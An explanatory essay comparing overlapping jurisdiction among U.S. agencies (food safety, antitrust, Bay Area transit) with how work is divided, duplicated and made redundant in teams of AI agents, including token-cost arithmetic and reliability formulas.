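# Overlapping jurisdiction in organizations and what it suggests for delegating to AI agents

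## What overlapping jurisdiction is, for agencies and for AI agents

Jurisdiction overlaps when two or more parties have authority over all or part of the same matter. This is common in government, where legislatures often give several agencies the same or neighboring tasks. Scholars of administration have argued since the 1930s over whether it does harm or good. It now also occurs when people give a job to a team of AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to pursue a task over many steps, with some freedom in how they do so.

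American food safety is an example of overlapping jurisdiction. Fifteen federal agencies administer at least 30 laws governing the food supply, according to *Food Safety*, a February 2025 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees nearly 80 percent of the supply, including fruit, vegetables, dairy products and most seafood. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, oversees meat, poultry, egg products and catfish. FSIS inspects far more often than the FDA. In 2023 it had about 6,500 inspection staff for some 7,100 establishments; they examine every carcass at slaughterhouses and visit processing plants at least once per production shift. The FDA had 432 investigators in 2024 for about 75,000 domestic facilities and 125,000 foreign ones, and it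 must visit high-risk domestic plants at least once every three years.

Other agencies have smaller roles in food safety. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention track illness and help states investigate outbreaks. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) also lists the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which limits pesticide residues on food, and the Department of Homeland Security, which watches for threats to the food supply.

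### Fragmentation, overlap, duplication, redundancy

People use these four words almost interchangeably, which causes trouble. A few plainer terms help separate them. A principal, such as a legislature, a manager or a user, hands over a task and sets its aims. A delegate acts on the principal's behalf. The delegate's mandate consists of its tasks and the powers it may use to perform them.

Fragmentation means that several delegates each hold a separate part of one larger task. The split between the FDA and FSIS is mostly fragmentation. In 2024, one *Salmonella* outbreak came from cucumbers, which the FDA regulates, and another came from charcuterie, which FSIS regulates. Together they caused 650 confirmed illnesses. Neither agency is responsible for *Salmonella* across the whole food supply. GAO asked the White House for a national food safety strategy in 2017, but as of January 2025, White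 House budget officials had no plans to write one.

Overlap begins where delegates' responsibilities meet. If a factory slices ham in one room and packs salad in the next, both FSIS and the FDA have work to do there. Duplication is the extreme case, in which delegates do the same work for the same beneficiaries, as when an FDA investigator and an FSIS inspector check the same cold store for the same hygiene faults in the same week.

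Redundancy is extra capacity that someone keeps to absorb a failure. The second visit to the cold store might be redundancy if the first inspector sometimes misses things. Comparing two job descriptions isn't enough to tell waste from redundancy; you also need to know how often the first delegate fails and whether the second would catch the failure. In Freeman and Rossi's example from offshore drilling, if the bureau that polices drilling safety grew lax, a Coast Guard inspection of the same rig might still find a fault.

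The auditors' own terms slightly favor the critics' view. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a guide for people reviewing federal programs, places the three terms on a continuum because fragmentation and overlap can be "harbingers of duplication". It also reserves "fragmentation" for cases where there is room to improve the service, so a division of labor that worked perfectly would not qualify. A neutral definition is better when people disagree about whether dividing the work is a problem. The guide does accept that having several agencies in one field may be appropriate or beneficial, and GAO's *Opportunities to Reduce Duplication, Overlap, and Fragmentation* (2026) repeats the point. Of the 38 new problem areas in the 2026 report, 17 concern duplication, overlap or fragmentation. One is organ transplantation, where two agencies within the same department share the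 oversight.

### Four ways for agencies to share authority

Freeman and Rossi avoid "redundancy" as a general label because it suggests literal duplication, which most shared authority is not. They sort shared authority into four types but do not claim that the list is complete.

Congress sometimes gives the same function to two agencies. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law, but they are not interchangeable. The Justice Department can pursue criminal penalties and triple damages, while the Commission tends to seek orders about future conduct and is independent of the executive branch. Presumably one of them could enforce the law alone, which makes this as clear a case of potential waste as any. The two agencies also have to agree on who leads each case and how aggressive to be, and they have disagreed over this more than once.

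Food safety and financial regulation are both examples of what Freeman and Rossi call related assignments, in which each agency has a distinct role in a larger scheme. In financial regulation, one commission regulates futures and another regulates securities, and both have claimed security futures, a hybrid of the two. The boundary looked clear when Congress drew it, but the invention of a product that fell on both sides created an overlap.

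With interacting assignments, agencies with different missions must cooperate on a particular job. Customs and immigration officers police the United States border, but agencies such as the Forest Service and the National Park Service manage most of the land along it, particularly in the West. The Fish and Wildlife Service must protect endangered species there. A new patrol road could concern all of them, but only the customs and immigration officers have border security as their main purpose.

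Required concurrence is the most restrictive type of overlap, because every delegate must agree before anything happens. A power line across federal land, for example, may need approval from numerous regulators and land managers, any one of which can stop it. Engineers would call this a series arrangement. Antitrust enforcement is closer to a parallel arrangement, in which any one delegate can act alone, since either agency can bring a case. Adding a delegate therefore makes action less likely in a series arrangement but more likely in a parallel one.

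Some divisions of authority are meant to keep agencies apart. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration writes and enforces workplace safety standards, while a separate commission hears the cases against employers. Congress wanted those cases heard impartially, and closer cooperation between the two agencies would undermine that. Overlap can also arise without anyone planning it. In 2007 the Supreme Court read the Clean Air Act as covering greenhouse gases, so the EPA's authority over vehicle emissions came to overlap with another agency's authority over fuel economy.

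### Three dimensions that reformers confuse

Freeman and Rossi's types describe what the agencies share. A second pair of law professors, Camacho and Glicksman (2013), in *Functional Government in 3-D*, describe the choices open to someone who wants to change the arrangement. They distinguish three:

- Authority can be centralized or decentralized. This concerns both the level of government that holds it and the number of bodies at that level.
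- It can be overlapping or distinct, depending on whether the bodies' mandates intersect.
- It can be coordinated or independent. Coordination ranges from merely announcing a decision to giving another agency a veto.

Camacho and Glicksman define overlap more strictly than usual. Two agencies overlap only where they share both a subject and a function. Function here means the kind of work, such as gathering information, setting standards or enforcing them. In the ordinary sense, the EPA and the FDA overlap on a head of lettuce, since both have authority over what may be in it. Under the stricter definition they do not, because the EPA sets the pesticide limit and the FDA inspects the lettuce. This definition is useful because it points to a remedy that people tend to miss, which is to give agencies in the same field different functions so that they do not repeat each other's work.

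The dimensions are not wholly independent, because a single undivided body that holds all the authority has nothing to overlap or coordinate with. Once there are two or more bodies, though, a reformer can change one dimension without changing the others, and this is how reorganizations go wrong.

In 2012, President Obama proposed merging six business and trade agencies into one department. The White House complained of overlap and its allies wanted more coordination, but the proposed remedy was centralization. The new department would have had four divisions, for small business, trade and investment, technology, and statistics, and Camacho and Glicksman point out that these seemed to overlap too. A small exporter might have faced the same confusion as before. Redrawing the six mandates, or requiring the six agencies to work together, would have addressed the complaint more directly.

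The Department of Homeland Security raises the same doubt. Congress assembled it in 2002 partly to stop intelligence agencies from working at cross-purposes, but Freeman and Rossi argue that overlapping and potentially conflicting functions remained within it. Some observers also blame the merger for making emergency management a lower priority than counterterrorism before Hurricane Katrina.

Camacho and Glicksman's third case, consumer finance, is less convincing. Before 2010, two banking regulators depended on fees from the institutions they supervised, and those institutions could choose between them, so the regulators competed by lowering their standards. Congress responded by moving consumer protection powers from seven agencies into a new bureau. Camacho and Glicksman argue that it should at least have considered mandatory coordination. They may be right, but regulators that depend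 on fees have a strong reason to coordinate badly, and the same law ended the competition between these two by merging one into the other. Centralization is sometimes the right remedy, but it is a mistake to choose it before identifying which dimension the problem lies on.

### How a team of AI agents is set up

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an AI agent, developers put the model inside a program that lets it use tools, for instance to search files, run code or send a message. The program carries out each call and returns the result to the model, which chooses its next step. The cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on time or money.

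A team of AI agents usually has an orchestrator, which divides a task among the other agents, called workers, and collects their results. If a user asks for a new payment page on a shop's website, for example, the orchestrator breaks the job into pieces and writes an instruction for each worker. A worker often starts with little besides that instruction, so if the orchestrator omits that the shop sells only in euros, the worker may never get that information. The workers are often copies of one model that differ only in their instructions, their tools and what they have read so far.

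Permissions determine which files each worker may change, which commands it may run, and which steps must wait for approval. Shared files typically contain the code itself and perhaps a list of who is doing what. Workers communicate everything else in messages, which they send directly to each other in some teams and only through the orchestrator in others.

Camacho and Glicksman's dimensions fit this set-up fairly well. Centralization corresponds to the number of AI agents and how much control the orchestrator has over them, overlap corresponds to their instructions and permissions, and coordination corresponds to their messages and shared files. If two workers keep overwriting each other's changes, the user can replace them with one (centralization), give each its own files (overlap), or make them claim a file on the shared list before editing it (coordination). Replacing them with one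 may fail if the job is too big for a single AI agent.

In an AI team, the two halves of a mandate, the task and the permissions, may not match, a problem that agencies mostly lack. The task is a piece of text that the model may misread, while ordinary software enforces the permissions. A worker whose instruction covers only the payment page may still be able to change every file in the shop, so its jurisdiction overlaps with everyone's in practice even though it is distinct on paper. This mismatch is easy to create because giving all the workers the same permissions takes less effort than tailoring them.

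Freeman and Rossi's four types also apply to AI agents. Two agents assigned to fix the same bug have the same function. If each works on a private copy of the code and the orchestrator keeps whichever repair passes the tests, the second agent provides parallel redundancy. If both edit the same file without knowing of each other, they are only duplicating work, and one repair may overwrite the other. Two agents have related assignments when one builds the payment page and the other builds the database behind it. Neither is doing the other's job, but the page will break if they record dates differently.

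Two workers have interacting assignments if one is told to make a site faster and the other to make it more secure. Both need to change the same settings, and a check that slows the site down may also keep thieves out. Deployment, the step that releases new code to customers, involves required concurrence when a testing agent and a security agent must both approve it. If the worker that wrote the code also evaluated it, the team would lose the separation that Congress built into workplace safety regulation.

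### Four positions and four questions

The oldest position, which dates to administrative writers of the 1930s, is that each task should have one owner and each subordinate one superior (unity of command), because shared responsibility wastes effort and makes it unclear who is to blame. A second camp, following the political scientist Martin Landau's 1969 defense of redundancy, argues that any single delegate can fail, so it is useful to have a backup. Others value overlap chiefly as a check, because delegates may pursue aims of their own and a principal who cannot watch them closely can let them watch and compete with each other. Freeman and Rossi represent a fourth view, that overlap is too useful and too entrenched to abolish and should be coordinated instead.

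These positions part on four questions, and on each of them evidence can help:

- Do duplicates fail independently? Insurance is worth little against common-cause failure, in which several duplicates fail together because of something they share, and copies of one model share a great deal.
- Should a principal duplicate the power to act or the power to refuse?
- When delegates share a mandate, do they neglect it or fight over it, and how often do they do neither?
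- Do teams of AI agents do better under a single line of authority, or when the workers can settle things among themselves?

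## The case for one owner per task

The classic statement of the case against overlap is "Notes on the Theory of Organization" (1937) by Luther Gulick, an American expert on public administration. He wrote it while serving on a committee that advised President Franklin Roosevelt on reorganizing the executive branch. The paper starts from the division of labor. Once people specialize, someone has to coordinate their work, and Gulick's main device for this is a hierarchy in which one person at the top directs a few subordinates, who each direct a few more.

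Gulick argued that each worker should have only one superior, because a worker with several "will be confused, inefficient, and irresponsible". He admitted that following this rule rigidly could produce absurdities, but thought they mattered little compared with the confusion that breaking it was certain to cause.

Unity of command does not by itself give each task one owner. An FDA investigator and an FSIS inspector who visit the same factory each have a single boss, but their work can overlap. To prevent that, a government also has to group its work by purpose. Everyone who works on the water supply, for example, would belong to one department under one director, whatever their profession. With both unity of command and grouping by purpose, each large task has one owner, and there is an unbroken line of authority from the head of government to the person doing the work.

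Gulick was less dogmatic about grouping than his reputation suggests. Besides grouping by purpose, he considered grouping by process (all the engineers together), by clientele (all services for veterans together) and by place, and he listed drawbacks for each. One drawback of grouping by purpose, he noted, is that nobody can divide a government's work into a few purposes that do not overlap.

### Why one owner should help

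The most obvious benefit is lower cost. Every delegate needs managers, records and knowledge of its field, so an organization with two delegates pays for these twice, even if the delegates never repeat each other's visits. Gulick pointed to a further saving, because a director who controls all the staff a job requires does not have to wait for other departments or bargain for their help.

Having one owner per task also prevents contradictory orders. If one foreman tells a worker to speed up and another says to spare the machine, the worker has to disobey one of them. Either the work stops while the worker asks which order to follow, or the worker chooses and so sets the policy. The risk grows quickly, because *n* superiors form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might disagree, which is 28 pairs for eight superiors. Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded scientific management, wanted eight specialized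 foremen over each worker, an arrangement Gulick called an error.

Giving a task one owner also makes it clear whom to blame. A legislature usually sees results but not effort. Suppose two inspectorates cover the same cold store and contaminated ham leaves it. Each can say that it relied on the other, so the legislature must either risk punishing a careful inspectorate or let a careless one off. With a single inspectorate, the legislature would know who was responsible, so the inspectors would have more reason to take care. Shared blame may even lead both delegates to abandon the task.

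Two reorganizations applied these ideas. Roosevelt's committee, led by Louis Brownlow, found more than 100 separate bodies that in theory reported to the president, and proposed grouping them into twelve departments. It objected especially to the independent regulatory commissions, because no elected official answered for them. Congress rejected the first bill in 1938 and passed a much weaker one a year later. In 1949 a commission led by former president Herbert Hoover counted 65 bodies and recommended cutting the number to about a third, mostly by grouping them according to purpose. That year Congress created the General Services Administration to buy supplies, manage buildings and keep records, which several older bodies had done before.

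The two commissions helped make one owner per task the official ideal of American government. But they are weak evidence that it works, because nobody ran the old and new structures side by side to compare them.

### Simon's objection and the replies

Herbert Simon made the best-known attack on Gulick in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), where he compared the accepted principles of administration to proverbs. Proverbs tend to come in contradictory pairs, so someone who has already decided what to do can always find one to justify it.

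Simon mainly objected that unity of command conflicts with specialization. If an accountant in a school department reports to an educator, Gulick's rule allows the finance department to advise the accountant about accounting but not to give orders. A second line of authority would bring more expertise to the accountant's decisions but cause some confusion. The gain may outweigh the loss, but neither principle provides a way to compare them. Simon added that supporters of unity of command had never published evidence for it beyond loose arguments, and that no real organization had ever followed it. Line officers, for instance, obey the accounting department's rules on how to order supplies.

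He did think a narrower rule was easier to defend. Several superiors may give a subordinate orders, but if two orders conflict, the subordinate should know whom to obey and should be penalized only for disobeying that person. This rule has a drawback too. If a city's training officer and its police chief disagree about how to train police, and the chief has the final say, the decision will be based mostly on knowledge of policing, with little weight given to knowledge of training.

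Grouping by purpose runs into a similar problem. School health belongs with the health department if the city groups its work by purpose, but with the school board if it groups work by the people served. A rule of one owner per task doesn't help until someone has decided what the tasks are, and a nurse examining a pupil is doing part of two tasks. This is probably the more damaging objection, because whichever department gets the nurse, the other still has an interest in the work.

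Simon's paper did lasting harm to Gulick's reputation, which some later scholars thought unfair. The political scientist Thomas Hammond argued in 1990 that the two men agreed on more than readers supposed, and pointed to the 16 pages Gulick had spent on the advantages and disadvantages of different groupings. But Hammond accepted that unity of command conflicts with specialization. In 2013 Ion Georgiou argued in *A Blast at the Past* that Simon had not shown this conflict. On his reading, Gulick's rule concerns the orders that reach a worker, while Simon's argument concerns the expertise that shapes a decision before anyone issues an order. The finance department can therefore persuade the educator, who then gives the accountant one clear instruction.

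Georgiou seems right about what Gulick meant, but the reply works best for workers who only carry out orders. An accountant makes technical decisions all day, and sending each one through the educator would be slow. Simon made a related point about hierarchies in which each manager has few subordinates. If two people in different departments need to settle something, it has to go up to a superior they share and back down.

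### What GAO's savings figure measures

GAO's yearly reports on duplication do not fully answer Simon's complaint about missing evidence. According to GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), which also flagged the split oversight of organ transplantation, action on its proposals since 2011 has produced about $774.3 billion in financial benefits, $49.3 billion more than a year earlier. Much of that total is unrelated to duplication, so it is larger than the amount the government has saved by removing duplication.

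GAO counts every proposal in this series that would save money or raise revenue, whether or not it concerns overlap. There have been 2,148 proposals, 145 for Congress and the rest for agencies. By March 2026, Congress and the agencies had carried out 1,538 in full and 124 in part. GAO calculates the dollar figure by adding the net present value of the benefits from fiscal year 2025 to the previous report's total, which runs to the end of fiscal year 2024. The estimates come from GAO's analysts, the Congressional Budget Office, the agencies and others. They cover different periods and rest on different assumptions, and GAO calls the total rough.

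The largest saving GAO lists is $169.8 billion, more than a fifth of the full total. It comes from a change in budgeting policy meant to keep experimental state Medicaid programs from adding to federal spending. GAO gives ten examples of large savings, worth about $288 billion together, and only missile defense, at $3.8 billion, is plainly a case of duplication. Another $48.8 billion comes from a drive to make agencies buy goods more like a single enterprise. If that counts as reducing fragmentation, the two make up 18 percent of the $288 billion. GAO chose these examples, so the share of the full total could be different.

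The forecast of savings has the same weakness. GAO expects $100 billion or more if Congress and the agencies act on every open proposal. Only one of those proposals is expected to save that much by itself. It would have Medicare pay the same price for a visit in a hospital outpatient department as in a doctor's office.

The missile defense case supports Gulick better. The Missile Defense Agency and the Space Development Agency risked developing similar satellites. In August 2022 they agreed that the Space Development Agency would develop the operational satellites and the Missile Defense Agency would specify what it needed from them. Some of the estimated saving has yet to arrive, because the estimate runs to 2029. GAO also recommends merging 23 cybersecurity providers within the Department of Defense that do largely the same work. For the 13 agencies that work against consumer scams, it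 asks the FBI to lead a shared strategy rather than recommending a merger.

The total also leaves out some of the harm that overlap may do. It covers only benefits to the federal government, so it excludes what a firm saves by no longer preparing for two inspections. Many improvements have no measurable dollar value. No one knows how much duplication there is, because the White House budget office's inventory of more than 2,600 programs still omits defense and foreign assistance, among others. But the total also cannot include the failures that a second agency would have caught, so a merger that saved $5 million and let one outbreak through would appear as a gain of $5 million.

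### Costs to the people whom agencies regulate

A firm that answers to several regulators is in much the same position as Gulick's worker with several bosses. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied this in China's public-private partnerships, in which a private company typically finances, builds and runs something like a toll road or a water plant for the government. They measured the redundancy among the government bodies involved and compared it with what it cost the contractors to comply with regulations.

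More redundancy went with higher compliance costs, which in turn went with a greater chance that the contract would end early. The relationship between redundancy and cost was curved, so the increase in cost was not always the same for each extra layer. These results held after Xiong and colleagues controlled for political and economic factors. Reforms that reduced the number of jurisdictions or centralized lawmaking weakened the effect, as a follower of Gulick would predict.

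This evidence is more direct than GAO's total because it concerns overlap itself and a cost that doesn't appear in government budgets. It still isn't proof, because complicated projects may both attract more regulators and cost more to run properly, and controls for politics and the economy would not necessarily account for that. The outcomes also cover only the possible harms of overlap, not its benefits. Some contracts should end early, and a second regulator may be the one who notices that a water plant is unsafe. But the finding shows why the parties who pay for overlap may object to it even when the agencies are content.

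### One owner in a team of AI agents

The three benefits Gulick expected have counterparts in AI teams. Giving each task one owner can avoid the cost of repeated work, prevent a worker from receiving conflicting instructions, and help a user who finds a fault identify which AI agent caused it.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a web research system in which an orchestrator divides a question among workers that search at the same time. At first, the orchestrator could give workers short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage." In one case, one worker looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Nobody had told those two to check each other's work, so the user paid for duplicate research without asking for it.

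Anthropic's remedy was close to Gulick's. The orchestrator must now give each worker an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Anthropic also limited the number of workers, because early versions sometimes created 50 for a simple query. One AI agent is enough to find a simple fact, a comparison may need two to four, and only complex research justifies more than ten. Schneier and Sanders (2026) remark in *AI & Humans* that this advice resembles a traditional manual on delegation.

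Dividing work cleanly can greatly improve results. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team of AI agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team succeeded by splitting the job among its agents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Such a list is ideal for one owner per task because it divides into companies with clear boundaries between them. Anthropic warned that most coding work divides less easily than research.

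Newer models have since replaced the mid-2025 ones used to get these results, and may notice duplication sooner. But the basic advice seems to have lasted. ZenML's *Engineering Reliable Multi-Agent LLM Systems by Starting Simple* (2026) summarizes more recent guidance from Anthropic to start with one AI agent and add others only when the need is demonstrated.

Simon's narrower rule may be more practical than Gulick's for handling conflicting instructions. In the team building a shop's payment page, a security worker might ask for an extra check that a speed worker wants to remove. The worker writing the page can take requests from both, as long as it knows to follow the orchestrator when the requests conflict. The conflict could be avoided by barring the two specialists from contacting that worker, but their knowledge would have to pass through the orchestrator, which may leave something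 out.

Some developers have written single ownership into their software. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents IMACS, a framework that borrows a chart from human management. Each role in the team is responsible (it does the work), accountable (it answers for the result), consulted or informed. When the program loads the team's description, it checks that at most one role is accountable, so a team with no accountable role also passes.

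Chen and colleagues then tested whether it matters which role is accountable. They kept the team the same and moved the accountable label from the chair to the critic, or removed it. When the team voted or debated, the label made no difference beyond noise, because those procedures never use it. It did matter when the accountable AI agent wrote the final answer. On questions that require combining facts from several articles, the average score was 0.34 out of 1 with the chair accountable and 0.42 with the critic. The chair and the critic ran on different models, so moving the label changed which model wrote the answer. Each test used only ten questions and three repeats, and the best choice of accountable role varied with the models.

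A single accountable role can provide a record of who had the final say, which helps the user find the source of an error and correct the instructions. The study by Chen and colleagues is not evidence that accountability makes an AI agent more careful, as Gulick thought it made workers, and it did not compare one accountable role with two.

### What a duplicated search costs

Developers pay for AI models by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. In Anthropic's data, a single AI agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team of agents used about fifteen times as many. At those ratios, if a chat takes 10,000 tokens, the agent takes 40,000 and the team takes 150,000. If the team has three workers that use 40,000 each, 30,000 are left for the orchestrator.

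Now suppose that two of the three workers run the same searches, as in the semiconductor case, and that the second adds nothing. Merging their assignments gives the following:

| Arrangement | Orchestrator | Workers | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three workers, two doing the same job | 30,000 | 120,000 | 150,000 |
| Two workers with separate jobs | 30,000 | 80,000 | 110,000 |
| One AI agent doing everything | none | 40,000 | 40,000 |

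The duplicate accounts for 27 percent of the bill. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that is 40 cents per question, or $4,000 a day for a company that runs 10,000 questions daily. The single AI agent is cheaper still, but it may miss much of what the team would find. Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in performance on a test of locating obscure information. Cutting usage to 40,000 tokens could therefore reduce quality. Replacing the duplicate with a worker on a new subject would cover more material for the same bill.

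Preventing duplication also uses tokens. If the orchestrator writes 300 extra tokens of boundaries for each of the three workers, and each worker rereads them at ten steps, the total is 9,900 tokens. That is about a quarter of what a duplicated search uses, so the longer instructions break even if they prevent one such search in every four jobs. Many providers charge less for rereading unchanged text, which would lower the break-even point in dollars.

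Sometimes a user wants duplicate work. Schneier and Sanders describe a system from Microsoft Research in which up to five teams race to finish the same task. Five teams typically produced an answer about twice as fast as one, with no loss of effectiveness. The computing cost only about doubled, presumably because the race ended once one team had finished.

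## The case for duplication as insurance

Microsoft's racing teams duplicated work to finish sooner, but people who defend duplication in government usually want a backup in case a delegate fails. Martin Landau made the classic version of this argument in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969).

Landau began with a flight he had taken, which made a safe emergency landing after a mechanical failure. The pilot told him afterwards that something had been wrong with the rudder, but that other features of the aircraft had made up for it. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable and adaptable because they are very redundant, and he wanted administrators to think about agencies in the same way.

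### Landau's argument

Landau attacked an ideal of organization much like the one behind the Brownlow and Hoover reforms. A passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post about military procurement, describes the ideal as a set of units that fit together exactly and never fail. An organization without backups needs such units because a single failure can stop the whole organization. In the post's example, a process has 100 steps that each work 99 percent of the time, so the whole process works only 36.6 percent of the time.

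One remedy is to improve every unit, but this gets expensive as the units approach perfection. Landau preferred to add redundant units. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown that enough redundancy can make a system of unreliable components as reliable as anyone likes. Landau emphasized how few extra units this could take, since each one reduces the risk of failure by a constant factor.

Landau's other main claim was that an organization with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" cannot detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* reprints his reasoning. Putting any plan into effect is an experiment, but without a control it doesn't show whether another plan would have done better. He therefore wanted agencies to follow several competing strategies at once and keep them separate. The 2022 post gives the example of rocket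 launches. The Department of Defense had been paying an average of more than $400 million per launch, and learned that a launch could cost less than $100 million only when SpaceX built a competing rocket.

The claim about errors is too strong. If contaminated ham leaves a factory, hospitals will report the illnesses whether one agency inspected the factory or two. A second delegate is most useful when results take years to appear or when no outsider can measure them. Even then, disagreement between two delegates shows only that at least one is wrong.

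### Duplicates and stand-ins

Landau's pilot relied on other parts of the plane, not a spare rudder. Those parts had their own jobs but could partly take over the rudder's. This is overlap rather than duplication, and Landau valued both. He admired living organisms because they can diagnose a fault, adjust to limit its effects, and then repair or block the faulty part.

Duplicates and stand-ins have different drawbacks. A duplicate, such as a spare part, is useless until something breaks, but then it does the job fully. A stand-in is useful every day, but when it fills in it usually does the job less well and may have to neglect its own work. When railroad workers strike, for instance, a bus company can carry the railroad's passengers, but more slowly and with less room for its regular riders.

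Later writers distinguished more kinds of redundancy. Allan Lerner's *There Is More Than One Way to Be Redundant* (1986) compared ways of designing redundancy into organizations. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, sorted military examples by whether the units are alike and whether their commander can use everything they produce or only the best of it.

| | Only the best output is useful | All the output is useful |
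|---|---|---|
| **Identical units** | True redundancy: several channels carrying one message | Expanded capacity: more armored divisions of the same kind |
| **Different units** | Mission overlap: bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, any of which could devastate an enemy | Portfolio diversification: fighter planes and anti-aircraft guns defending the same cities |

The left column is closest to insurance. Expanded capacity is redundant only if it exceeds what the task requires. When the United States went from five armored divisions to 16 during the Second World War, it was mostly adding fighting power.

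Blanken and Lepore don't think all redundancy is useful. They blame some of it on military services that want bigger budgets, and cite the Thor and Jupiter missiles, which the Air Force and the Army developed separately in the 1950s. One general called them "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet." But before anyone knew whether either missile would work, the second program protected against the failure of the first, though less than it would have with a very different design. Once both worked, keeping the second program provided much less protection.

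### The formula for independent duplicates

Suppose there are *n* duplicates, each of which fails with probability *p*, and the task succeeds if at least one of them works. If the failures are independent, the probability that all of them fail is

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *pⁿ*.

With *p* = 0.1, one delegate fails one time in ten, two both fail one time in a hundred, and three all fail one time in a thousand. Using three delegates instead of one triples the resources needed and makes failure a hundred times rarer.

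This result holds only if the duplicates fail independently, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely. If all three can fail for the same reason, one in a thousand is too optimistic. Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011) states the same condition and gives the standard example of an airliner that has several engines but can fly on one.

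Under the formula, each added agency saves less than the one before, so at some point another is not worth its cost. If a failure would cost the public $10 million and a single agency fails one year in ten, the expected loss is $1 million a year. A second agency cuts this to $100,000, which saves $900,000. A third saves only another $90,000. If each agency costs $200,000 a year to run, the legislature should pay for the second but not the third. If a failure would cost $100 million, the third would be worth funding too.

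The formula also holds only if someone can recognize a success. That is easy with engines, since a dead one is obvious, but harder with judgments. Suppose three laboratories test the same ham, each gets the wrong result one time in ten, and nobody can tell which to believe. The majority is wrong whenever two or three laboratories are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. That is much better than the 0.1 for one laboratory, but 28 times the 0.001 that the formula gives.

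Doran describes how some legal scholars apply this reasoning to poverty relief. In 2009 the federal government spent over $66 billion on food stamps and $52.8 billion through a tax credit for low earners. Having both should make it more likely that help arrives if one program fails. But they are not duplicates, because only people with earnings get the credit. A parent who loses a job may lose the credit but still get food stamps, so food stamps are more like a backup for the credit.

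Doran attributes redundant programs to congressional committees protecting their territory. The committees' subjects overlap, and each creates and keeps programs of its own, so Congress ordinarily does not choose redundancy on its merits. This doesn't refute Landau, because accidental redundancy can still protect against failure. But it means that nobody has worked out how many duplicates are worth paying for, so the formula would be a poor defense of the 82 federal programs for teacher quality that existed in 2011.

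### What the Bay Area transit studies found

The best-known test of Landau's argument concerns buses and trains in the San Francisco Bay Area. Around 1980, some 35 organizations provided or oversaw public transit there, and critics called the system chaotic. The federal transit administration commissioned researchers at Berkeley to study it, according to *Coordination Without Hierarchy* (1992) by Chisholm, who was one of the researchers. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor wrote the study's volume on reliability and later developed it into a book, *Parallel Systems* (1985).

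Bendor (1980), in *Redundancy in Public Transit*, tested two hypotheses: that rival planners would search harder for alternatives, and that rival operators would make service more reliable. He compared three regions:

- In the Bay Area, separate organizations ran the buses and the rapid-transit trains, and their routes overlapped.
- In Washington, D.C., one organization ran both.
- In Minneapolis–St. Paul, organizations competed over planning rather than service.

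The Bay Area system was more reliable than either of its parts. Two long strikes stopped the buses, while mechanical faults and labor disputes disrupted the trains. Because the two organizations were almost completely independent, trouble in one did not impair the other.

This finding is unsurprising on its own, because two parallel services should be more reliable than either one alone, as long as the one still running has room for the extra passengers. Whether two operators do better than one with the same money is a harder question, and the only evidence on it is the comparison with Washington. The single operator there was more reliable than Bendor expected, largely because its engineers had chosen a conservative design. Technology may therefore explain as much of the difference as organization does.

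Still, the strikes show a risk of merging the services. If the bus drivers and train crews had worked for one employer under one contract, a dispute might have stopped both services. Washington's managers also struggled to integrate the two services and gave the old bus system too little support and attention, a problem that has little to do with breakdowns.

In the Twin Cities, the two main rivals were a transit commission that favored rail and a regional council that favored buses. Legislators could therefore hear each plan criticized by people with the staff and the motive to find its flaws. This fits Bendor's hypothesis about planning, but it is a single case. It is also hard to say whether a wider search led to a better transit system, because nobody can observe the system a single planner would have built.

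*Redundancy in Public Transit. Volume II* (Viton, 1980) examined whether merging the Bay Area's main bus and train operators would help. It concluded that if both operators tried to maximize profit, they would deliberately offer different services and so attract more riders. This prediction depends on an assumed profit goal, which public transit organizations rarely have.

The researchers were also close to the theory. Landau worked on the Berkeley study, and Chisholm says he owes Landau his deepest intellectual debts. Three regions are too few to separate the effects of organization from those of geography, equipment and labor relations.

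*Is Public Bus Transit a Competitor or a Subordinate to Public Rail* (Drukker and Winston, 2023) examined costs in a larger sample, covering bus systems in 94 American metropolitan areas, 28 of which also had rail. Having a rail system significantly increased the cost of running the buses, and newer rail systems increased it more. This added cost is part of the premium for insurance through duplication. The study did not measure how much riders gain when one service covers for the other, so it doesn't show that the premium is too high.

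### The 1989 earthquake

Duplicate routes proved useful in October 1989, when the Loma Prieta earthquake cut the Bay Bridge and several elevated freeways. Direct losses exceeded $8 billion, but people could still get around the region. In Access Magazine, Melvin Webber, a Berkeley planner who had also worked on the transit study, attributed this mostly to redundancy. Drivers used other bridges, and commuters switched to ferries or to trains running through a tube under the bay, parallel to the broken bridge. Most people settled on a new route after trying alternatives for a week or so.

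The tube helped partly because it had a lot of unused capacity, which an efficiency expert might have counted as waste in an ordinary year. It could help only because it also survived the earthquake that broke the bridge.

Webber contrasted this with Santa Cruz, which lies behind mountains crossed by only one major road. Landslides and cracks closed the road, emergency equipment could not get in, and the city was nearly isolated. But Santa Cruz was closer to the epicenter, so it would probably have suffered more even with a second road.

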